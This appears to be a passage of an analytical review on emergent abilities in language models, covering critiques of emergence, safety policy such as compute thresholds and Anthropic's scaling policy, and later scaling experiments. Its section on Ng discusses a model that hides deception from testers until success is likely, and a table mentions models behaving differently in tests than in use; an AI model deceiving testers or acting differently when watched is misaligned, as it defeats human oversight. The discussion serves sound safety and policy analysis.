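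Barak rightly presents this result as support for the critique, since the researchers found a way to detect hidden progress. But they knew which weights to watch because they had chosen the positions themselves. A developer who suspects that a large model has partly learned a dangerous skill does not have that information.

Quanta also quoted Xia "Ben" Hu of Rice University, who thought that larger models would inevitably borrow knowledge from other tasks and models, so better metrics might explain emergence in current models but not in future ones. Hu gave no evidence for this, but if it is true, a forecast based only on a task's own past scores would miss gains from those other sources. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, whom Quanta quoted as well, hoped the dispute would lead people to build "a science of prediction" for language models. In his reply to the critique, Wei pointed out that nobody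 has tested every possible task.

### Ng on deception

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, extended the argument for gradual progress from arithmetic to deliberate deception. *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (Ng, 2024), a letter in his newsletter, describes a game of hide-and-seek with his children. His five-year-old daughter told her three-year-old brother to say that she was in the bathroom while she hid in the closet. Ng heard every word she whispered, and the boy overacted badly.

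Ng illustrated the critique with a "combination lock" metric, which requires ten digits to be right at once. He argued that a person's ability to do mathematics, reason or deceive grows gradually and that AI's will too, although he warned that comparisons between human and machine learning can mislead. He concluded that harmful uses of AI would also grow gradually, giving people "plenty of time to spot issues in advance" as long as they kept testing and monitoring their systems.

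The step about the combination lock is sound. The step about deception rests almost entirely on the comparison with children, which is probably misleading. Small children lie long before they can do it well, so their parents see them fail. A year earlier, Steinhardt had published a calculation in which a model trained on human ratings never tries to deceive anyone until its chance of success passes about 91 percent. The model's skill at deception grows gradually, as Ng expects, but nobody sees clumsy attempts.

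Testers could still track the model's skill at deception by telling it to deceive them. Ng could accept this because his confidence was conditional on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The remaining disagreement is over whether developers will run the right tests, which the critique does not address.

"Plenty of time" is a claim about calendar time, but Ng gave no dates or rates. If a model's success rate at deceiving testers rose by 5 percentage points with each doubling of training compute, going from 50 to 90 percent would take eight doublings. People would have eight years to respond if developers doubled their compute once a year, but two years if they doubled it every three months. The plot of success against compute would show the same gradual rise in both cases.

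Some of Ng's historical examples are stronger than others. He described the language models BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 as points on a continuous spectrum, and wrote that many people in the field had seen GPT-3 as a promising step in text processing long before ChatGPT. He added that public perception of a technology can shift abruptly for social reasons. This explains well why ChatGPT surprised people who had not been paying attention. He also described AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol as the result of many years of gradual improvement. But Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo as a break in the trend, and even Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress in the 2021 debate, said its successor, AlphaZero, was probably ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

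### In-context learning and "no existential threat"

A separate argument for calm concerned prompts rather than metrics. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) attributed most emergent abilities to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. On their account, a large model suddenly does well on a task because scale and instruction tuning have together made it better at following examples and instructions, not because it has learned that task or become a better general reasoner.

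Lu and colleagues tested 18 models, ranging from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks in more than 1,000 experiments. They used models with and without instruction tuning, and prompts with and without solved examples. Models with instruction tuning and examples showed the familiar jumps. When the researchers removed both, only 2 of 14 tasks that earlier work had listed as emergent still showed emergence.

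This result is useful evidence about where the abilities come from, but it is less clear that it makes them less real. People normally use examples and instructions to get a language model to do a task, and developers add instruction tuning before they release a chatbot. Testing a model without these shows what it does when nobody has properly explained the task. If every success that depends on a prompt counts as in-context learning, almost nothing a model does in practice could count as emergent, so the result depends a good deal on how emergence is defined.

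The finding can also support either side of the takeoff debate. If in-context learning improves predictably, forecasters could track one general ability instead of hundreds of separate ones, which would support the case for continuous progress. But a broad jump requires a common cause, and a single ability that makes many tasks possible at once could be one. Which reading is better depends on how steadily in-context learning improves, and the count of 2 tasks in 14 doesn't establish that.

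Lu and colleagues already made a bold claim about safety in the preprint, writing that the lack of evidence for emergence was "indicative of the complete lack of latent hazardous abilities in LLMs" (large language models). They found that unprompted models did not improve suddenly on twelve tasks, which isn't enough to support the word "complete". Tests of unprompted models also can't rule out latent abilities as Hendrycks and others had used the idea, meaning abilities that stay hidden until somebody finds the right prompt.

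In August 2024 the work appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference in the field, and the university of one of its co-authors announced it to the press. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) went well beyond a claim about 14 tasks:

- Language models remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", because they cannot master new skills without explicit instruction.
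- Developers can go on deploying models trained on ever larger datasets without safety concerns, although people can still misuse them.
- Larger models will follow detailed prompts better, but are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

Harish Tayyar Madabushi, the co-author at Bath, added that it would be premature to regulate AI because of perceived existential threats. Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who led the research, was more careful in the same press release, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She claimed only that evidence was lacking for complex thinking skills associated with specific threats.

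The experiments compared existing models with and without help. They did not involve training larger models, so they give no direct evidence about what further growth would bring. The need for instructions is also a weak safeguard. A criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers will supply them, and a company can give an instruction as broad as "increase our profits", which leaves nearly every decision to the model. The university acknowledged that models could be misused, but its examples were fake news and fraud.

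Each retelling left out some of the study's limits. GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* reported that the researchers had found no existential risk from artificial intelligence as such, and that models "cannot eventually grow smart enough to kill us all". The study had covered only language models of up to 175 billion parameters, so it could not have shown what models would eventually be able to do.

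In February 2025, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) repeated the argument for policymakers in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He wrote that the research had shown that these models have no emergent reasoning abilities. He allowed that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential threat, but advised governments to concentrate on existing problems such as fake news.

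The university's forecast that larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills proved wrong. A commenter on Barnett's old post quoted early results from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, on which even small models had scored 25 to 50 percent. The person reporting those results found near-copies of at least three questions online, so the scores probably overstated what the models could do. Later models removed that doubt, and language models now solve research problems in mathematics. Tayyar Madabushi could fairly point out that much of this improvement came from new training methods rather than from larger models alone. But his advice to governments concerned language models in general, and a regulator who relied on it would have planned for models that could not reason.

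### Looking for the weaker version

The best argument left to continuity proponents is that a weaker version of an ability usually exists before the strong one, and people can look for it. This doesn't require them to foresee AGI. Schaeffer and colleagues supplied some of the methods for finding weaker versions: using enough test questions to detect a success rate below 1 percent, giving partial credit, and testing more models at intermediate sizes.

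One reader of the critique argued on LessWrong that an AI that can design 90 percent of a pathogen may do no harm, while one that can design all of it could kill everybody. The reader therefore wanted researchers to look for continuous measures that correlate with the dangerous ability, and thought they would hurt their own efforts by assuming that deception will be emergent and unpredictable.

In a hypothetical example of such a search, a laboratory is worried about a ten-step chemical synthesis. Its current model gets each step right 70 percent of the time, so it completes the synthesis in about 3 percent of attempts, and twenty trials will more likely than not produce no successes. The staff then do eight of the steps themselves and leave two to the model, which succeeds about half the time. This shows them that the model is close, without a scaling law. They can repeat the test with each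 new model, handing over more steps as the models improve, to find out how much help is still needed.

This form of the argument does not depend on the critique being right about every benchmark. Christiano argued in 2018 that somebody will be able to build a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely capable one. He based this on investors' incentives, not on metrics. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, first cites the rarity of large jumps in the history of technology as evidence for continuity. It then cites the record of broad benchmarks, which bear more directly on general capability than edit distance on arithmetic problems does. The company infers that its safety methods do not have to work for arbitrarily capable systems, but adds that foresight is still needed even if progress is continuous.

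"Usually" allows for exceptions. If success depends on finding one method, as when a model learns to carry digits, the model may never show partial competence. The search also works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If the laboratory tests its model on chemistry and finds little to worry about, it still doesn't know whether the model can persuade an employee to hand over a password.

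## Emergence in regulation, official letters and company policies

A government deciding whether to require safety tests mainly needs to know whether developers can tell, before release, what a new model will do. It doesn't have to settle the takeoff debate first. Developers might fail to predict a model's behavior because a score jumps, a forecast is slightly off, or nobody ran the right test. People who appealed to emergence in policy documents from 2022 onwards rarely separated these causes, and the metric-artifact critique applies mainly to score jumps.

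### Anthropic's proposals of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues ended their 2022 paper with five recommendations, only one of which was about jumps in capability. They suggested using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, to find out when and why these jumps occur.

Ganguli and colleagues' other four recommendations would make sense even if every ability improved smoothly. They recommended that governments give academics computing power, because companies were training nearly all the large models. They put the cost of training a model like GPT-3 at one to ten million dollars, compared with about five billion for the Large Hadron Collider. They also recommended that developers practise red teaming and publish their methods, and that funders pay for tools that search across many prompts for unknown abilities, since a fixed set of questions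 measures only known ones. Finally, they recommended that companies experiment with giving outsiders some power over release decisions, for instance by electing board members who represent civil society.

They argue for red teaming because people use these models in open-ended ways. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had adapted GPT-3 to tell stories, but players who typed the right things could get it to discuss any subject. The game seemed to have one use, but it gave the public access to almost everything GPT-3 could do, without any sudden jump in the model's abilities.

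Large developers now red-team their models routinely, and the US government opened a pilot of a national computing resource for researchers in January 2024.

### The "unexpected capabilities problem"

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) used the emergence findings to make a fuller case for regulation. Its 24 authors, from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, were concerned with highly capable general-purpose models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon. They thought regulators would face three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models spread quickly.

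They called the first of these the unexpected capabilities problem. It includes several different kinds of surprise.

| How the surprise happens | Example | Could it still happen if every score rose smoothly with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| A score jumps between one model size and the next | Unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi | Only if the forecast is poor |
| Nobody runs the right test | There are too many possible tasks to try them all | Yes |
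| Users find a better prompt after release | Asking the model to reason step by step | Yes |
| Somebody adds tools or further training | Giving the model a calculator and a search engine | Yes |
| The model behaves differently in tests and in use | A dangerous behaviour first appears after release | Yes |

Surprises of these kinds are worse when models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted the parameters on several websites. A developer in that position could discover a dangerous ability after it was too late to withdraw the model.

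Anderljung and colleagues based their main rules on the whole list. During training and immediately afterwards, developers would test a model for dangerous abilities and check whether it reliably does what they intend. Outside experts would examine it too, and the results would determine how the developer could release it. If the tests found no severe risk but left real doubt, the developer would restrict access to the parameters and watch the model closely for a period such as 12 months. The developer would also repeat a lighter assessment about every three months, because users keep finding new techniques, and would need to be able to withdraw the model at short notice. A regulator who thought all abilities improve smoothly could still want all these rules, because people can miss a gradual improvement.

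One of their additional suggestions, more closely tied to the scaling curves, is that developers should avoid large jumps in capability between one model and the next. A standard could define "large" as a multiple of the computing power used for the biggest model known to be safe. For example, if that model used 10²⁵ FLOP and the permitted multiple were five, the next model could use up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or half as much if better algorithms had meanwhile doubled what each operation achieves.

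A rule like this works best if the continuity proponents are right and abilities improve gradually, because the safety of one model is then good evidence about the safety of a slightly larger one. If an ability can instead emerge anywhere within a fivefold increase in compute, the rule guarantees only that somebody will test the model soon after the ability appears. That is still useful, because a developer who increased compute fiftyfold in one step might face several new abilities at once.

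Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to predict a new model's abilities from small-scale experiments before training it. This proposal is in tension with their claim that specific abilities are hard to predict, although they said the practice needed further development.

#### Their answer to the critique

They published about ten weeks after the critique and discussed it in an appendix. They gave two reasons for thinking it did not comprehensively disprove emergent capabilities.

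Wei argued that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, as when people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. This is a good reason to care about exact-match scores, but it doesn't show that they are hard to forecast.

Their second reason is more useful for policy. Even if some smooth measure could predict the hard one, forecasters often don't know in advance which measure to choose, and different choices give different predictions. They asked whether a wrong answer in mathematics is "less wrong" when it is numerically close or when it results from a single wrong operation. If the problem is 12 × 3, a model that answers 35 is off by one, and a model that answers 4 has divided instead of multiplying. Scoring by numerical distance favors the first model, while scoring by the number of mistaken steps may favor the second. A regulator would have to pick a scoring method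 before knowing which one tracks success in larger models.

The European Union has since adopted much of this programme. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers risk assessment, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Several of the largest developers have signed it. Neither the EU AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order on AI limits how much bigger each new model may be.

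### Open release

Some of the same people applied the argument to open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model's parameters. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers not release some future models this way, at least at first. They wrote that it is hard to know when a model has crossed a dangerous line, because abilities have often appeared unexpectedly or come to light only after release. They cited Wei and colleagues for this. Wei and colleagues' evidence is mostly scores plotted against scale, which supports the claim about unexpected abilities better than the one about late discovery.

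The argument depends mainly on developers being unable to take back an open release. If a company runs a model on its own computers and users discover that it can help with a cyberattack, the company can add a filter or switch the model off. People who have downloaded the model can keep using it and remove its safeguards. Users could disable the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. People can also train a downloaded model further, with nobody checking what they train it on.

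If each new model has a 2 percent chance of containing a dangerous ability that nobody finds before release, then after ten open releases there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one such ability is permanently available. The calculation is the same whether those abilities appeared abruptly or developed over several generations of models. Uncertainty about what a model can do is enough to justify care with an open release, because nobody can reverse it.

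The same uncertainty is also an argument for openness, because outside researchers who can inspect a model may find a hidden ability sooner. Seger and colleagues accepted that outside evaluation is useful, but thought developers could get much of its benefit with less risk by giving auditors special access or releasing a model in stages. They recommended that testers be allowed to train the model further before any open release, because criminals could do so afterwards. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to release.

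Governments have not settled how to treat open models. The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open release.

### Anthropic's test schedule

In September 2023 Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set safety levels loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level requires stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below. The company left the higher levels undefined because they would apply to systems that nobody had built. It compared the process to building an aeroplane while flying it, and expected to revise the policy quickly.

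If a company can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear, it has to decide how often to test for one. The first version of the policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so doubling training efficiency counts the same as doubling compute. The policy also required tests every three months, to catch gains from better prompts, tools or further training.

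A fourfold interval is adequate only if abilities don't rise too sharply. GPT-3's three-digit addition illustrates what tests at that interval might have found. The GPT-3 models all trained on the same amount of text, so their compute grew in proportion to their size. If accuracy followed the critique's formula from slightly below 13 billion parameters up to 175 billion, tests at fourfold intervals would have given about 0.01, 8 and 50 percent. Tests at every doubling would have added readings of about 0.8 and 27 percent.

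With a hundred questions, the first of the three tests would almost certainly show no correct answers. The second shows that the ability is developing, if the testers treat 8 percent as a warning. If they had decided to act only above 40 percent, they would discover the problem only after a model had passed the limit. The policy therefore relied on warning signs well short of the dangerous ability, with a safety margin to cover growth between tests.

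So Anthropic could adopt this schedule without believing in sharp jumps. It needed to think that it couldn't forecast the exact scale at which a danger would appear, and that a model somewhat below that scale would show signs of it. Continuity proponents also make the second assumption. If a dangerous ability could appear within a single fourfold step, with no detectable sign beforehand, a company following the schedule would find it only after training the model.

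Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. A later edition adds recommendations for the whole industry, in a table that lists particular dangerous capabilities and the protection each would call for. Because the rules are arranged by capability, nobody has to guess the scale at which a danger will appear, but the rules depend on tests that can detect it.

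### The letter that called emergence "debunked"

On 14 December 2023, the three Republicans and three Democrats who led the US House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would fund outside research, and they wanted it to award the money openly and on scientific merit. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (press release, Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) reports their complaint that findings in AI safety are "often self-referential" and miss the improvement that comes from answering expert criticism.

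They gave emergence as one example, writing that a claim to have found emergent capabilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". They cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Microsoft researchers published in March 2023, for the claim and Schaeffer and colleagues for the debunking.

The two papers are about different models and different questions. The Microsoft researchers had early access to GPT-4 and tested it on a wide range of problems, including mathematics, programming, law and drawing pictures with code. They argued that because of this breadth, GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. They did not plot scores for a series of models of increasing size, so their main claim did not depend on a jump that a better metric could smooth out. Schaeffer and colleagues relied on GPT-3 models and already published benchmark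 results, and ran no experiments on GPT-4. Even if they were right about every case they examined, that would not change how well GPT-4 could program.

There were reasonable objections to the Microsoft work. Many of the tests were informal, and outsiders couldn't repeat them on the same version of the model. The committee leaders could have used these points to support their argument about scientific quality, since neither concerns metrics. The word "debunked" was also stronger than anything the critics had concluded.

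The mistake is awkward in a letter that asks others to be rigorous, but it barely weakens the main request, because open competition for research money is a good idea whether or not abilities appear suddenly. The members also warned that developing good tests of trustworthiness for successive generations of models could take years. If they are right, that is a reason to fund the research early, because developers will release several new models in the meantime. The institute went ahead, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

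#### Georgetown's explainer

In 2024, researchers at Georgetown's CSET wrote an explainer to clear up confusion about emergence for policymakers. It says the letter called Wei and colleagues' paper debunked, but the letter cites the Microsoft paper. Wei and colleagues' paper would have been a more sensible target, since the critique set out to answer it.

CSET's own account is more careful than the letter. It focuses on how hard it is to find a smooth measure before anyone has seen a jump, and illustrates this with an experiment on biological weapons by the research organisation RAND. Groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours drawing up attack plans, which RAND then had scored. The models of the time did not seem to help. Such plans have no obvious equivalent of counting wrong digits, so it would be difficult to say how much larger a model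 would have to be before it helped.

Designing and carrying out such trials also took almost a year after GPT-4's release. And tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. For example, an automated search may find a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions even when a tester can't.

CSET called for much more research on measuring and predicting abilities, including their effects outside the laboratory, but proposed no particular rule. It noted that earlier attempts at forecasting had produced mixed results. This advice holds as long as prediction is imperfect. But CSET added that sudden jumps would be worse than gradual surprises because they leave less time to respond, so the research is more urgent if abilities emerge suddenly.

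### Thresholds based on training compute

Regulators mostly used training compute to decide which models to examine. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

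Advocates of compute thresholds often appeal to emergence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in existing ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the ability to design biological weapons may emerge in future models, probably first in those trained with the most compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple, imprecise first filter that picks out models for closer study, including tests of their abilities.

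Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as one possible threshold three months before the executive order. They estimated that training a model of that size would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone, so the threshold would spare academics and small companies. Developers can also calculate a model's training compute before they train it, when its abilities cannot yet be tested. The group made no firm recommendation, because they knew of no rigorous way to tell beforehand whether a planned model would be dangerous. They also noted that a fixed threshold would become less suitable as algorithms improved, and suggested lowering it by a formula, much as governments adjust sums for inflation.

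A threshold like this can make sense even if nothing sudden happens at 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the chance that a model has some dangerous ability rises smoothly, from 1 percent at 10²⁵ FLOP to 10 percent at 10²⁶. A government that can examine only a few models a year could sensibly start at 10²⁶, just as it might set a speed limit without believing that cars suddenly become dangerous at that speed. Sharp jumps at unknown scales would be a stronger reason to examine large models, but they would also make the threshold harder to choose, because there would be less reason to trust that smaller models are safe.

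#### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, was among the 24 authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*, though not all of them endorsed every claim in it. A year later, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the thresholds in the executive order and the EU AI Act were shortsighted and likely to fail. Neither the US nor the EU had explained why it chose its threshold. By her account, no model in use as of July 2024 exceeded the US threshold.

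Part of her evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion, and Llama 3, also with 8 billion, easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. Better data and training methods account for much of the improvement. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it do more computation while it answers, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

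Her comparisons are sound, but they use parameter counts, while the laws use operations. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as the smaller Llama 3 model, but Llama 3 trained on about four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. Falcon is still the weaker model despite this large advantage, which shows that compute is a poor way to rank models built by different people in different years.

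Hooker also noted that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, and that some tasks follow them much better than others. Code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been erratic. Companies mostly use scaling laws to plan their next training run, but a legislature wants a number that will still make sense several years later, which requires the long-range extrapolation that researchers do worst.

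Hooker cited Wei and colleagues for the claim that abilities appear unpredictably, and Schaeffer and colleagues for the claim that performance on tasks is hard to forecast from scale. The two papers were used on opposite sides of the takeoff debate, but she could cite both because her objection requires only that forecasts be poor, and would hold even if no ability had ever improved suddenly.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave a partial answer in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect and insufficient measure, but thought it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds would be better, because regulators can use both. This is convincing as long as the compute threshold only determines which models to test, since a false alarm then wastes some testing time. Hooker's objection is strongest where a government treats models below the threshold as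 safe, because an efficient small model could then escape attention.

Hooker proposed replacing the fixed compute threshold with a moving one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combined compute with tests of the abilities they were worried about, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10 percent, which would keep the workload manageable. The European Union similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60 percent of the median. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 165. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would cover all of them, while a rule covering the top 10 percent of 165 models would cover 16 or 17.

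But a percentile measures how models compare with each other. If 50 of the 165 were dangerous, the rule would miss at least 33 of them, and if none were, it would still send 16 or 17 for inspection. The tests in the index also require a finished model, so regulators could not act before training. Combining the two rules seems better than using either alone. Regulators could use compute for early notice and tests to decide what happens next.

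#### Where the thresholds stand

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU AI Act already lets regulators classify a model by "indicators and benchmarks" as well as by compute. This matters because a developer could train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP and is nearly as capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed this technique among the main threats to compute-based rules, along with extra computation at the time of use and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

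The European duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the American executive order that had made the 10²⁶ figure well known. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule, also used 10²⁶, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025. California's governor signed a law using the same figure in September 2025.

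### Unpredictability without jumps

The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts writes for governments, now makes the more modest claim that new capabilities can emerge unpredictably. Its second edition, published in February 2026, lists this among the difficulties of managing risk, along with the poor understanding of how models work internally and the fact that tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in practice.

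Someone who fully accepts the metric-artifact critique can agree with that statement. To refute it, a critic would have to accurately forecast new models' abilities in the areas that governments worry about, before anyone trained those models.

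## Later tests: whether sudden gains persist and can be forecast

Wei's reply to the metric-artifact critique left open whether jumps still appear under gradual metrics and whether a smooth measure can forecast an all-or-nothing score before anyone trains the larger model. Researchers have since found jumps that still appear under gradual metrics, and they have forecast some all-or-nothing scores quite accurately, but neither result holds for every task.

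### A threshold in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University plotted benchmark scores against average training loss instead of model size or compute. They trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same architecture and the same mix of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each was trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. This gave them dozens of points per run, so their curves lack the wide gaps that weakened the 2022 evidence.

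Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school-level math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. Their scores on these four benchmarks stayed close to chance, so nobody could have predicted from those scores alone that larger models would improve.

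Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two gradual metrics, the probability a model gave to the right option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold, which looks like the hidden progress that the metric-artifact critique describes, but it stayed no better than chance until then. This version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so a model that gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75, the chance score. A model that always gives option A 70 percent and the others 10 percent gets 1.02 on average. If that model only becomes less overconfident and gradually spreads its probabilities evenly, its score will fall smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75.

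A smooth curve under a softer metric doesn't always mean that a model is gradually acquiring the ability, which is a problem for anyone who uses the Brier score as an early warning. However, the scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The experiment is good evidence that improvement can start abruptly, but not that models go from failure to mastery in one step.

The shared threshold also matters to whether many abilities can appear at once. Scores on GSM8K, which requires a written answer, and MMLU, which offers four choices, began to rise at about the same loss. That looks more like a broad jump than most of the 2022 results do, but it covers only four benchmarks, two of which are Chinese counterparts of the others. Learning the multiple-choice format can't easily explain the threshold, because scores on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt, improved from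 the start. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters more. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU tests knowledge at up to professional level.

#### Turning the threshold into a forecast

If researchers know the loss at which an ability appears, they can work out how big a model has to be to reach it. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use the scaling law

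L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. A model reaches a threshold loss η when

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.34. If the true threshold η is 2.15 instead of 2.20, the model will need about 36 percent more parameters than expected, which is a small error by the standards of this field. The harder problem is finding η, because nobody can identify it from the scores until some model has passed it. Du and colleagues also warn that losses are not comparable between models trained on different text, and that larger models may bring further thresholds.

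Even a known threshold may not hold when training changes. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who gave Llama 2, a mainly English model with 7 billion parameters, further training in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version saw only the new language, and the other also saw 20 percent English. The two versions predicted the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, the version with some English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version without English never had a similar gain. Within the first 2,000 steps, the version without English had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which could not be detected from the loss.

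#### A sharp change that researchers could predict

Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. Models below a certain size, or trained on a mix with too small a share of biographies, learned almost nothing from them even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but above these thresholds they learned a great deal. The change was sharp even in the loss, so the metric can't be the cause.

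Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it lowers the total loss most. Learning a rare fact is not worth the space until the model is large enough for the next improvement on web text to be worth even less. From this they derived a rule for how often a fact must appear in the training text before a model with M parameters will learn it:

minimum frequency ∝ M^−(α + 1)

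If α is 0.3, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 20 times rarer. Gu and colleagues checked the rule on the biographies and on facts from Wikipedia, using several families of public models. The result covers only factual knowledge and some simple reasoning tasks, but it contradicts the assumption, common on both sides of the takeoff debate, that sharp gains must be unpredictable.

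### Many copies of the same model

Nearly all the curves in this dispute are based on one training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. Zhao and colleagues asked what would happen if they changed only the seed.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, which require a method that works beyond the lengths seen in training. To make this possible, they had the models write answers backwards and marked each digit's position. They varied the models' width and depth separately and trained a couple of hundred copies at each size. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that had largely learned to handle longer sums and one that had not, with few in between.

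In a hypothetical example of how this affects a scaling curve, successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score 5 percent, and only the share of successful runs changes with model size.

| Model | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Second | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| Third | 65% | 60% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 82% | 90% |

As models get larger, the odds of success change gradually and the average result rises steadily, but the most common result jumps from 5 to 90 percent. A laboratory that trained one model of each size would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, which it would probably report as an emergent ability. With the same odds, about one laboratory in eight would see the second model succeed and the third fail.

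Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their real models, and it did not depend on exact-match scoring. The two groups remained when they scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure. On another task that involved counting, the average score fell over some ranges of model size even though the successful runs kept improving. This is one possible explanation for why larger models do worse before they do better on the tasks Wei had pointed to.

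The researchers still found some abrupt change. Models with one layer never learned the longer sums, however wide they were, and success became possible quite suddenly at three layers. But the first successes came at smaller sizes than the jump in the most common score, so an evaluator who trained many small models and looked at the best of them would get an earlier warning than one who trained a single model at each size.

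The evidence from actual language models is thinner, because training a large one hundreds of times is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues took two models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. They trained 80 copies on each mixture. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the right form. At 10 percent, one group of copies still scored near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. When questions made up more than 20 percent, all 80 copies did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model consistently reached that level when questions made up 10 percent.

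Here too, the two groups were visible in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group at p < 0.001. But much of the gap is between failing to give a valid answer and guessing among four options, which is a modest ability. It is also unclear whether new training runs at the largest companies vary this much. If they do, a developer can at most forecast the probability that its next model will have a given ability, since it will train that model only once.

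### Scores from more than a thousand public models

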